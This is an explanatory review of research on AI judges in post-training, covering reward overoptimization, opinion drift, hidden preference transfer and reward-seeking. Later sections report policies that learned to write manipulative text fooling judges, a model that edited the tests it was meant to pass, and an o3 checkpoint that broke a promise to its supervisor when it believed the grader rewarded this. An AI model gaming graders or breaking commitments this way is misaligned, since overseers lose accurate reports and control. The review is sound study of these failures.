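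A policy can raise its judge's score without improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) documented this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using one model to stand in for true preferences and training reward models to imitate it. The reward models' scores kept rising during training while the stand-in's scores began to fall, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

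Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer AI judges. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, score answers to a wide range of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models of four sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to give the same scores, using about 164,000 of these examples. Each Qwen3 model served as the judge in GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps. gpt-oss-120b scored the results but was not used in the GRPO training.

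Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them. By the end of training, the outside judge's scores had fallen for every policy. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. Judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies that the outside judge rated highly, but those policies had learned to write manipulative text that fooled the outside judge too.

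These scores measured general quality, so the runs don't show whether a model picks up its judge's opinions. They do show that a judge can do well on a fixed test and still fail in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers (0.88, where 1 is perfect), but the policies exploited it in training. Adding a rubric for each instruction raised the agreement to 0.90, and the policies exploited that judge too.

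The matched-pair audit also uses fixed answers, so an auditor should repeat it partway through training with matched pairs written in the policy's current style.

### Opinions after ordinary preference training

Bhatia and colleagues did the run that comes closest to training with an ordinary AI judge on contested opinions. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which nobody had planted a political bias. Its labels for about 61,000 answer pairs come from AI ratings of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well each answer follows instructions.

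They trained with PPO, DPO and simple preference optimisation (SimPO). SimPO learns from preference pairs, as DPO does, but doesn't compare the policy with its starting point. It raises the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one, and pushes much less once the gap reaches a set margin. For PPO, they first trained a reward model on the preference pairs.

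Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting drift as minimal to none, but not all of their figures for three topics fit that description. In each cell, the first number is the change in the share of supportive answers and the second is the change in the share of opposing answers. The remaining answers are neutral.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05, +0.01 | +0.07, +0.06 | +0.11, 0.00 |
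| Immigration | +0.11, 0.00 | +0.02, +0.10 | +0.18, −0.01 |
| Climate change action | +0.20, −0.01 | +0.01, +0.10 | +0.27, −0.03 |

The city council would not see a 27-point rise in its adviser model's support for rent control as minimal. Each topic had only 50 questions, so the smaller changes could be noise. The rises of 0.20 and 0.27 are probably real if answers varied no more than in the earlier rent-control example, where 50 questions were enough to detect a shift of about 16 points.

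It is less clear that these shifts reflect the judge's opinions. Under PPO and SimPO, nearly all the movement was from neutral to supportive. Support is the left-leaning side of all three issues in American politics, so the pattern fits the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found in ordinary reward models. But it also fits a judge that simply rewards direct answers. If the starting model supported climate action far more often than it opposed such action, turning evasive answers into committed ones would mostly add support.

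Nobody measured how much the UltraFeedback labels or the reward model favored particular opinions, and nobody repeated the run with that lean removed. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that ordinary AI feedback can noticeably shift a model's opinions, but weak evidence about why.

Bhatia and colleagues also trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset with human preference labels, and found little change in stances on abortion. To explain why stances were generally stable, they compared the two answers in each pair. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. If both answers take the same stance, the label can't train a policy to favour one stance over another.

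This explanation is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that a dataset is safe. A few pairs that differ in stance could still influence the model if their labels all favor the same side. PPO could also pass on opinions through its reward model, which scores new answers that the policy writes. Those answers can differ in stance even if the training pairs did not, and the reward model may have inherited a preference for one side from its base model.

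### Pairs built to differ in stance

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a planted bias. They took 9,453 prompts related to their 11 topics and had a large Qwen model answer each one twice, once in support of the topic and once against it. They then labelled the pairs without an AI judge, marking the supportive answer as preferred in every pair in one version of the dataset and the opposing answer in the other.

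They then trained a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters from two starting points. One had gone through supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, in which 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. The other had gone through it on Alpaca, in which 67% were supportive. Averaging their published results over the 11 topics gives the following changes in the stance that the labels favoured:

| Method | WildChat start, support favoured | WildChat start, opposition favoured | Alpaca start, support favoured | Alpaca start, opposition favoured |
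|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.36 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.11 | +0.27 |
| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

DPO moved the WildChat model a long way in either direction on abortion, raising support by 0.84 with one set of labels and opposition by 0.90 with the other. The researchers conclude that DPO shifts a model only partway when the labels go against its existing tendency. That fits the result on immigration, where opposition rose by 0.46, but on abortion the model adopted whichever side the labels favoured.

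On one topic, however, the policy moved in the opposite direction from the planted labels. When the labels favoured support for racism, DPO made the policy less supportive of it, by 0.07 from the WildChat start and by 0.24 from the Alpaca start.

Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that PPO largely preserves the stances established by fine-tuning, which they attribute to its KL penalty. The Alpaca results make this doubtful. In a Llama model first fine-tuned on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition more than DPO did on average, and by as much as 0.54 on economic and social policy. The published changes for a Qwen model also fine-tuned on Alpaca are identical to those for Llama, which looks like a copying error, so this evidence comes from only one model.

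A more likely explanation is that PPO can reward only answers that the policy writes. The WildChat model was neutral on abortion at least 86% of the time, so the reward model scored few answers that took a side. The Alpaca model took sides more often, so PPO had more of these answers to reward. DPO doesn't depend on what the policy writes, because the dataset supplies the answers. The factor p(1 − p) in the formula for the shift expresses the same limit.

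The comparison between methods isn't entirely fair, because the DPO runs used a learning rate 20 times as high as the PPO and SimPO runs, which may account for part of DPO's larger effect. The researchers attribute SimPO's small shifts to its margin, since the training signal fades once the preferred answer is far enough ahead of the rejected one. Changing the size of the margin made little difference.

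In their tests with PPO, a larger β held the policy closer to its starting point, as expected. With DPO, they report that a smaller β meant less drift, the opposite of what the exponential formula predicts for a fully trained policy. Anyone who plans to limit an echo by adjusting β in DPO should try at least two values and measure the result.

### Unbalanced sets of opinions

The planted labels in those experiments all favoured one side. A real judge is more likely to favour a side 55% or 70% of the time. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that, although its feedback came from a corpus of survey answers and not from an AI judge.

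The researchers used multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys and compared two groups at a time, divided by political party, education or religion. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers differed: 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They wrote 25 rewordings of each question in one half of this set to train on, and kept the other half out of training.

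They then built 11 training corpora for each pair of groups. In the first, none of the answers came from group 1; in the second, 10% did; and so on up to 100%. They trained three base models of seven or eight billion parameters along five paths:

- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

In the main experiment, every stage before the last used a balanced corpus, so the policy usually reached the last stage without a strong preference for either group.

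Let n₁ and n₂ be the number of questions on which the trained policy gives group 1's and group 2's most common answer, and let p be group 1's share of the corpus. Then

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

amplification = agreement − p if p is above 0.5, and p − agreement if p is below 0.5.

Suppose 70% of the corpus gives the Democrats' answer, and the trained policy gives it on 85% of the questions where the policy's answer matches either party's. The policy's agreement is 0.85, and its amplification is the difference from the corpus, 0.15. A policy can therefore have a clear preference and still have zero amplification, if the corpus leans the same way by the same amount.

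The table gives the average amplification, in percentage points, across the five paths and the eight unbalanced mixtures between 10% and 90%. Each range covers the three models.

| Groups divided by | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Party | +11.5 to +12.1 | −5.4 to +0.8 |
| Education | +5.5 to +14.2 | −17.7 to −11.9 |
| Religion | +11.6 to +14.1 | −4.8 to −4.2 |

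A policy that always sided with the majority of the corpus would average 25 points, the highest possible. On covered questions, most of the models got about halfway to that maximum.

On questions that training didn't cover, the policy's answers still moved towards the side with more of the corpus, especially for mixtures between 30% and 70%, and then levelled off. The scores were negative because the answers ended up less one-sided than the corpus. An auditor who tests the adviser only on such questions could therefore detect the shift but miss the amplification on subjects that training did cover. Rewordings of the training questions are worth testing separately, since residents will ask about those subjects too.

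Liu, Xu and colleagues recorded only the policy's most likely answer to each question, which could have produced amplification by itself. A policy that had learned a 70–30 split perfectly would still be recorded as giving the majority answer every time. They therefore repeated the analysis with the policy's full probabilities, and the pattern remained. It also held across different random seeds and prompts, with full fine-tuning instead of a small adapter, with instruction-tuned starting models, and with general task data added to the corpus.

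Amplification fell when the policy wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option. The policy still picked up the corpus's preference, but its agreement rate closely matched the corpus, with a 70% majority producing roughly 70% agreement. GPT-5.4 wrote the example reasoning for these runs, and reasoning that a policy develops on its own might not have the same effect.

The training path affected amplification more than the model or the groups did. SFT alone and the two paths ending in DPO amplified the most, and the two paths ending in GRPO amplified the least. SFT amplified strongly even though perfect imitation of the corpus would only reproduce its proportions, so a policy that overshoots its training data has not necessarily been through reinforcement learning.

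### Opinions that spread through unrelated tasks

A model can also pass on its opinions through training data it writes on unrelated subjects. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's answers. For each pair of groups and each training path, they picked two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one leaning towards each group. Each version answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, which covered common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained three smaller models on those answers.

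The researchers measured the difference in agreement between a small model that had learned from the first version and one that had learned from the second. If distillation passed on only skill at the tasks, the difference should be close to zero. It was positive for every training path, test, pair of groups and small model they reported, including on opinion questions that the larger models had never trained on.

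The larger models had similar agreement scores, but the amount of transfer depended on how they had acquired their preference. Transfer was largest after SFT followed by GRPO and smallest after SFT followed by DPO.

This adds another possible cause of drift in the city's adviser. If the same model writes example answers for the adviser's fine-tuning and later judges its answers, the adviser may take on that model's opinions before scoring begins. Finding no political content in the fine-tuning data would not rule this out, because the mathematics answers contained none either. This change would not be an echo, since the judge's scores did not cause it.

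### Twelve verdicts about capital cities

The most detailed evidence on what a model learns from an AI judge concerns facts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". The runs used GRPO for 120 steps with a KL penalty of 0.2. An answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" always earned 0.5.

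Most of the judges were open models about the same size as the policy, and they saw no reference answers. Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the reward depended on whether that probability passed a cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.5, the judge built on Qwen3.5 accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, so its policies learned to answer everything. The researchers therefore raised the cutoffs, and at the strictest one, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

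Before training, Llama could name 187 capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After training with the Qwen judge at that setting, it refused to give 98% of them, although it still named the capitals of present-day countries. None of these questions had appeared in training.

A few of the judge's verdicts caused this. Among the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of those correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of the 12. The judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, but the strictest cutoff was about 0.98, so the answer got no reward.

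Yue and Vance confirmed this by setting the verdicts by hand. They copied the Qwen judge's decisions at a much more lenient cutoff, where it accepted as many answers as the official answer key did, and changed only its verdicts on the 12 correct answers. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when the grader rejected them all. There were three runs of each kind, with refusal rates of 0–13% in the first group and 79–100% in the second.

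A similar test, using the decisions of a stricter judge, shows how few verdicts it takes:

| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The judge changed which questions the policy refused but hardly affected how many, so the usual summary figures would not have revealed these effects. In the lenient test, policies that lost the category said "I don't know" to 6% of new questions overall, versus 8% for policies that kept it. Across all three trivia datasets, policies trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for policies whose grader rejected correct answers at random.

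Training made the policies less willing to answer but left their knowledge of the capitals almost intact. The researchers tested this by blocking the words "I don't know" during generation, which forced each policy to give its best guess. After training with the strictest judges, Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the questions it had refused, and Qwen for 90%.

### When the policy is more extreme than its judge

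The policies often turned a judge's partial doubt into a firm rule. Llama's results with a judge built on OLMo 2 are a clear example. The figures cover only correct answers that Llama knew before training.

| Judge's cutoff | Judge rejects, former states | Policy refuses, former states | Judge rejects, present-day states | Policy refuses, present-day states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As lenient as the answer key | 44% | 7% | 11% | 0% |
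| Accepts half of all answers | 63% | 65% | 25% | 0% |
| Accepts 35% of all answers | 84% | 89% | 46% | 5% |

At the strictest cutoff, the judge rejected 46% of correct answers about present-day states, but the policy refused only 5% of questions about them. For former states, the policy's refusal rate was slightly higher than the judge's rejection rate. The gap between former and present-day states therefore grew from 38 percentage points in the judge to 84 in the policy.

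At the strictest cutoff, Llama refused more former-state capitals than its judge rejected, with all four judges. Qwen refused fewer than its judge rejected in seven of eight comparisons across the two stricter cutoffs. But the difference between former and present-day states, which is the closer parallel to a lean, was wider in the policy than in the judge in seven of the eight pairings of policy and judge at the strictest cutoff.

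### Why five judges did no better than one

At the strictest setting, Yue and Vance found large losses even with a majority vote of five judges, which should cancel out the judges' separate mistakes. Qwen no longer correctly named 85% of the former-state capitals it had named correctly before, and for Llama the figure was 95%.

The vote failed because the judges made the same mistakes. On the capitals dataset, when one of four judges from different developers rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. The five-judge vote was better overall than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 crucial answers, depending on the policy. A less strict vote would have rejected only 2 to 4 of them, but the researchers didn't train with it.

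A panel of judges would have the same weakness with opinions. If three judges have leans of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 towards rent control, their average score still has a lean of 0.2. Adding a similar judge would not help, but adding one with a lean of −0.6 would bring the average to zero. The ordinary reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested shared a left lean, so the leans of judges from different developers may not cancel. An auditor has to measure each judge's lean on each topic before relying on a panel.

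### Why GRPO amplified least in one study and overshot in another

GRPO produced the weakest amplification in the survey experiments, but in the trivia experiments it turned mild doubts into near-total refusals. The KL penalty can't explain the difference. It discourages a model from drifting away from its starting point, so it should have weakened the effect in the trivia experiments, where Yue and Vance used one with a weight of 0.2. Liu, Xu and colleagues used none with GRPO in the survey experiments.

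A better explanation is how much the answers in a group differ, since a unanimous group provides no training signal in GRPO. In the survey experiments, each answer was an option number. If the policy picks one of two options 50% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will be unanimous. At 95% the figure is 66%, and at 99% it is 92%. A policy that strongly favors either option therefore gets little training signal from GRPO.

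Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. It fits their finding that amplification was weakest when DPO came just before GRPO, because DPO made the policy very confident. Amplification stayed strong in the reverse order, which also fits, because DPO takes its answers from the corpus and doesn't depend on variety in what the policy writes. They did not test the explanation directly, for instance by raising the randomness of the samples.

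In the trivia experiments, the policy could say "I don't know" for a guaranteed reward of 0.5. Suppose it gives seven answers naming a capital and says "I don't know" once. "I don't know" gets an advantage of +2.65 if the judge rejects the capital and −2.65 if the judge accepts it. Over many questions of the same kind, the judge's more common verdict determines which response the policy learns. If the judge accepts 40% of the correct answers about former states, an answer earns 0.4 on average, so the policy scores highest by saying "I don't know" to every such question, including those where the judge would have accepted its answer. If the judge accepts 60%, the policy scores highest by answering them all.

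This explains the general shape of the results but not the details. At the lenient cutoff, the Qwen judge rejected only 30% of Llama's correct answers about former states, yet the policies trained with it refused 42%. Yue and Vance tested a simple rule based on expected reward, and it predicted the differences between judges badly.

The two studies suggest checking the adviser's answers before training. If most groups of eight answers contain both support and opposition, GRPO can amplify even a small lean. Training will probably change the adviser slowly at first if nearly every group is unanimous, although free-form answers vary much more than option numbers do. An adviser that can always get a middling score by declining to take a side may end up declining on every topic where answers that take a side rarely score well.

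### From factual doubts to opinions

The trivia experiments are about doubt over facts, and nothing in them measures a political stance. Their most useful result for opinions is probably the distinction between preferences that spread to new questions and preferences that don't. Yue and Vance divided each effect on new questions by the same effect on training questions, so that 0 means it stayed put and 1 means it carried over completely:

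| What the grader did | Carried over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Rewarded wrong answers chosen by a random-looking rule | 0.01 |
| Rewarded particular wrong answers that other judges rejected | 0.09 |
| Rewarded long answers | 0.67 |
| Rejected correct answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

A policy generalises from features it can detect in a new question or in its own answer, such as the answer's length and, presumably, whether it supports tenants. If the judge consistently favours tenants, that lean should therefore spread to housing questions the judge never scored. If the judge gave one answer about one street a high score by chance, the effect would probably stay with that question. The survey experiments only partly support this prediction, since opinions on uncovered questions moved less than the corpus did.

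The twelve verdicts covered only 1.6% of the 750 training questions. If the same share of the adviser's training questions involve evictions, and the judge treats them all the same way, the adviser could learn a rule about evictions. A check on the average lean over all 750 questions would almost certainly miss it.

Two features of the experiments probably made the effect stronger than it would be for opinions. The cutoff turned a probability of 0.96 into a reward of zero, whereas a judge scoring the adviser from 1 to 10 would take off only a little for a small doubt. Refusing is also easier to learn than switching from opposing rent control to supporting it, because the same three words work for every question, while supporting rent control requires a different argument each time.

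As a first step towards studying open-ended answers, the researchers had two untrained models respond to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, and two judges score the responses. The judges' rejections of harmless answers were spread fairly evenly over the categories, so there was no blind spot to pass on, and the researchers did not train a model on the task. It is still unknown whether a blind spot spreads in the same way through longer answers.

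Blocking refusals is also useful for studying a model's opinions. A question such as whether to adopt rent control has no correct answer to check for, so an auditor can block refusals in both the starting model and the trained one and check whether their stances differ.

Yue and Vance also found a grader that avoided most of the damage without an answer key. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the policy. If at least 20 of the samples gave the same answer, the grader rewarded that answer during training. Otherwise, it rewarded only "I don't know". Policies trained this way refused to answer about one in ten of the questions about capitals of former states that they could have answered correctly. On new questions, they scored about as well as policies trained with the answer key.

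This method would be a poor way to train an adviser on contested questions, because it would amplify the model's own opinions even though it removes the judge's. If 22 of the model's 32 answers favoured rent control, the method would reward only the answers in support, so the share of supportive answers would move from 69% towards 100%.

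## Hidden preferences, and models that guess what the grader wants

An auditor who looks only at answers on contested topics can miss two kinds of influence. A judge's preference can pass to the policy through scores on text that has nothing to do with the topic. A policy can also learn to work out which stance its grader rewards, and its stance then depends on what it takes the grader to want. (A *grader* is anything that scores a model's answers, including an AI judge or a set of automatic tests.)

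### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

Magistrali and colleagues used two copies of the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, one as the policy and one as the judge. For each prompt, the policy wrote five continuations of a short list of numbers. The judge's system prompt told it that it loved a certain animal, such as cats. The judge gave no verdicts in words. Instead, the researchers calculated how probable it found each list with that prompt and with an ordinary one:

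preference score = log-probability with the cat prompt − log-probability with the neutral prompt.

The highest-scoring of the five lists became the preferred answer, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected answer. The training data contained only numbers. After training on these pairs, the policy answered multiple-choice questions that asked it to pick its favourite from five animals.

DPO raised the policy's preference for cats by 5.5 points, compared with a control trained on a neutral judge's choices. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected lists, the preference fell by 7.9 points. Both runs used the same lists, so the 13.3-point gap between them must come from which lists were labeled as preferred. Supervised fine-tuning on the selected lists produced a gap of only 1.2 points.

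The effect was much less consistent across animals, which the researchers say is still a challenge. It was weakest for pandas. A second round of judging and training strengthened the shift in some cases.

Subtracting the neutral score isolates the hidden preference in a way that ordinary training does not. Suppose the judge gives two lists these log-probabilities:

| | Cat prompt | Neutral prompt | Difference |
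|---|---|---|---|
| List A | −39.8 | −40.0 | +0.2 |
| List B | −36.1 | −36.0 | −0.1 |

With the subtraction, list A wins. Without it, list B wins easily, because the judge finds B more typical whatever the judge's favourite animal is. Kim and Choi estimate that, in a design like theirs, removing what the judges have in common takes out 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect. The cat experiment therefore shows that preference labels *can* carry a hidden preference, but not that a judge's ordinary scores do.

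### Training on the judge's full score

Kim and Choi trained two small policies, a Llama model and a Qwen model with one to two billion parameters, using GRPO for 80 steps. The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model, with a favourite animal that came either from its system prompt or from fine-tuning on 400 preference examples. The policies wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.72, and the rules excluded the animals' names. The reward was an ordinary score, the log-probability that the judge gave the whole list, with nothing subtracted.

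The researchers combined two policies, two kinds of list, two ways of giving the judge its preference and six pairs of animals into 48 combinations, which they call cells. Each cell used the paired-run design, with one judge for each animal in the pair. The researchers dropped two cells before training because the starting policy broke the format rules too often. They established transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about one in 20 such findings should be false. An 18th just missed that threshold. In all 18, the policy moved towards the judge's animal.

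The shifts were tiny. The researchers measured the probability the policy gave one animal's name relative to the other's when completing sentences about its preferences. In a typical cell with transfer, this likelihood ratio differed between the two runs by a factor of about 1.07. If the two names were the only options and the runs were equally far on either side of an even split, one policy would choose elephants 50.9% of the time and the other 49.1%. Across the 18 cells, the factor ranged from about 1.02 to 1.18.

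The animals the policies named mostly stayed the same. Sampled answers shifted towards the judge's animal in two of twelve cells, by less than one percentage point in each. Neither shift is statistically significant after correcting for twelve tests, and one of the two cells had no established transfer to begin with.

An ordinary audit would almost certainly miss this. If answers vary as much as in the earlier rent-control example, detecting a 2-point shift would take about 3,300 questions. Log-probabilities on matched pairs are more sensitive than sampled answers, but the auditor would still need paired runs to cancel out the larger change common to both runs.

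The hidden route also matters much less than even a slight lean on the topic itself, which could in theory raise support for rent control in the city's adviser model from 50% to 88%. Auditors have the most reason to check the hidden route when a stage of training contains no contested questions, because they might otherwise assume that the judge's opinions couldn't matter there.

Kim and Choi use standard GRPO, but their language-model judge scores each answer by the probability it assigns to the text, whereas most prompted judges give a rating. This difference may matter less than it seems, since replacing the eight scores in each group with their ranks didn't detectably change transfer in the two cells where they tried it. But a judge that gives most answers a 7 would lose most of that ranking. Magistrali and colleagues made only a preliminary attempt with judges that write out their choices.

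### Why the preference sometimes gets through

This can work even though nothing in a list of numbers shows a love of elephants, because a language model's answers all share the same weights. Making one list more probable slightly changes the probability of every other text, including "elephant" in a sentence about favourite animals. In a toy policy that Soubki and colleagues trained, each answer had a separate probability, so a trait that no answer displayed could not change.

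For a single training step, Kim and Choi write the judges' effect on the policy's preference as approximately

step size × sum over all lists of d × k,

where d is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for a list, and k measures how much making that list more probable also raises the preference for the first judge's animal. If the elephant judge favours lists with a positive k, the policy moves towards elephants. If it favours equal numbers of lists with positive and negative k, the pushes cancel. This is the covariance from the forecast of stance shifts, applied to text that takes no stance.

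The formula leads to four stages, and transfer can fail at any of them.

| Stage | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | The animal affects the judge's scores for unrelated text | Present in 45 of 46 cells |
| Absorption | The favoured lists are ones that push the policy towards the animal | Varied widely, and was even negative in some cells |
| Transfer | The pushes add up over training | Established in 17 cells, with one more just short |
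| Behaviour | The shift reaches the answers the policy gives | Seen in 2 of 12 cells, neither conclusive |

The judges' preferences depended on surface features of the text. With invented words, the judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each judge favoured larger or smaller values depending on its animal, but the direction was unrelated to the real animal's size. Most of these number preferences remained when the prompt changed from "You love" to "You hate", so they came largely from the presence of the animal's name. The stated attitude still made some difference in training. The researchers ran six experimental settings with each prompt, and transfer occurred in five when the judge was told it loved the animal, three when told it hated the animal, and two when told only that it had read about the animal.

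This suggests that mentioning tenants in every line of the adviser's grading prompt might affect the judge's scores on unrelated text, even if the prompt never asks the judge to favour tenants. Nobody has tested this for political topics.

Absorption was the better guide to where transfer would occur. Across 40 pairs of animals, with judges given their preference in a prompt, absorption correlated with transfer at 0.63. But it did not predict the outcome of individual runs. The alignment between the judge's scores and the policy's preference kept changing as the policy moved. Late in training, its sign matched that of the final shift in 51 of 102 recorded pairs of runs, no better than chance.

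The last stage could fail because the shift missed the form of the name that the policy uses to begin an answer. One Llama policy shifted twice as far on sloths and lemurs as on warblers and slugs, yet only its choices between warblers and slugs changed. For that pair, the shift had reached the capitalised singular, "Warbler", which is how the policy begins a direct answer.

### Judges built on other models

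Changing the judge's underlying model made transfer much weaker. When a Llama model judged the Qwen policy, or the reverse, none of the 46 cells showed established transfer. Kim and Choi also tried two eight-billion-parameter judges, one from each family, on eight cells where transfer had occurred before. None of those 16 combinations showed established transfer, even when the judge and policy came from the same family.

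These judges' scores still showed detectable animal preferences. But the judges favoured different lists, and the differences in their scores correlated with those of the policy's own judge at only 0.12 or less.

Transfer may still have occurred without being detected, especially since the effect is so small to begin with. But the pooled data show that it was clearly weaker with judges from the other family. The adviser's developer has most reason to worry when the judge is a copy of the adviser's own starting model. Using a judge from another family probably reduces this risk, but it doesn't stop the judge from directly favoring one side when it scores answers on rent control.

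### Predicting the transfer of unwanted traits

Kim and Choi then asked whether they could use the early stages to anticipate harmful cases. They gave some judges a preference for being rude, harsh or persuasive, and paired them with judges that preferred being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies again wrote only invented words or numbers. They did 40 pairs of runs in each of twelve cells.

Before training, the researchers measured absorption on lists from the starting policy. The three cells where it was closest to zero never showed transfer. In each of the other nine, the policy started to move in the predicted direction. By the end, the researchers had established transfer in six cells, but in two of those the policy had moved *away* from the judge's trait because the alignment reversed during training.

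Rude and harsh judges did change how the policies described themselves. For example, a harsh judge made the Qwen policy more likely to describe its own manner as harsh. The choices implied by the policy's probabilities shifted in the judge's direction in three cells, by at most one percentage point. The researchers measured what the policies said about their manner, which does not show that they treated users more rudely.

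A developer can use this method to check a judge before training. They list traits that would be unwelcome in the finished model, give the judge each trait and its opposite in turn, and have it score a pool of the starting policy's texts. If a trait shows up in the scores and also matches what would change the policy during training, the developer can try a different judge or reword its prompt.

Rewording is an unreliable fix. Replacing one sentence in the prompt removed the effect in one cell, but in a test on 12 pairs of animals, the wording with more absorption also had higher transfer for only 3 pairs. The developer would have to measure transfer again after each change. The check also needs access to the policy's weights, and it covers only traits that somebody thought to list.

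### A habit or a guess

Suppose that after training, the adviser supports rent control in 76% of its answers. It may have picked up a habit of arguing for rent control because such arguments scored well and became more probable. Or it may have learned a more general strategy of inferring what the grader rewards and writing that. Both versions would give the same answers to questions like those in training, and get the same scores.

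If both advisers learned that the grader now rewards opposition to rent control, the one with a fixed habit would still support it, while the one that guesses what the grader rewards would switch to opposing it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second pattern *reward-seeking* and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A belief here is a claim the model acts on as if it were true.

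A reward-seeking policy can also guess wrong. If its prompts often mention tenants, it may infer that the judge favours them and drift towards rent control, even if the judge has no lean. Højmark and colleagues note that current models make mistakes about their graders, and that further training typically reduces them. Until the mistake is corrected, an auditor would find that the policy had drifted without a lean in the judge to explain it.

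Reading the model's reasoning catches only some reward-seeking. On tests designed to bring it out, two versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned openly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be the simplest test, but Højmark and colleagues avoided this because a capable model may not believe the statement or may recognise that it is being tested. In one of their transcripts, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer.

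Instead, they changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of memos, articles and other documents, written by a language model, that treated a made-up claim as fact. One such claim was that OpenAI's code grader rewards double quotation marks. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on it, so there was no behaviour to copy.

A single claim turned out to be ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks may conclude that users like them too, and use them for the users' sake. The researchers therefore set the grader against a second authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks and the leadership single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

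gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the feature) − logit(rate when the other authority prefers it),

where logit converts a rate into log-odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that version, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it also means the test's absolute readings are less trustworthy than changes between two versions of a model.

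### Reward-seeking during one training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the grader's gap grew simply because later checkpoints were better at learning from documents.

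In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
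|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. The fall to 9% shows that its honesty depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded.

Training that rewards cheating seems to have a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to edit the tests it was supposed to pass. That version shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

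The o3 result comes from a single run and may not be typical. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, LessWrong, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have learned less reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues needed many rounds of adjustment to get their documents to work, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean only that the set-up was poor.

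These experiments show that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. None of them measured opinions, and it is unknown whether training with an AI judge has this effect on a model's stances on contested questions.

### Why varied training may favour guessing

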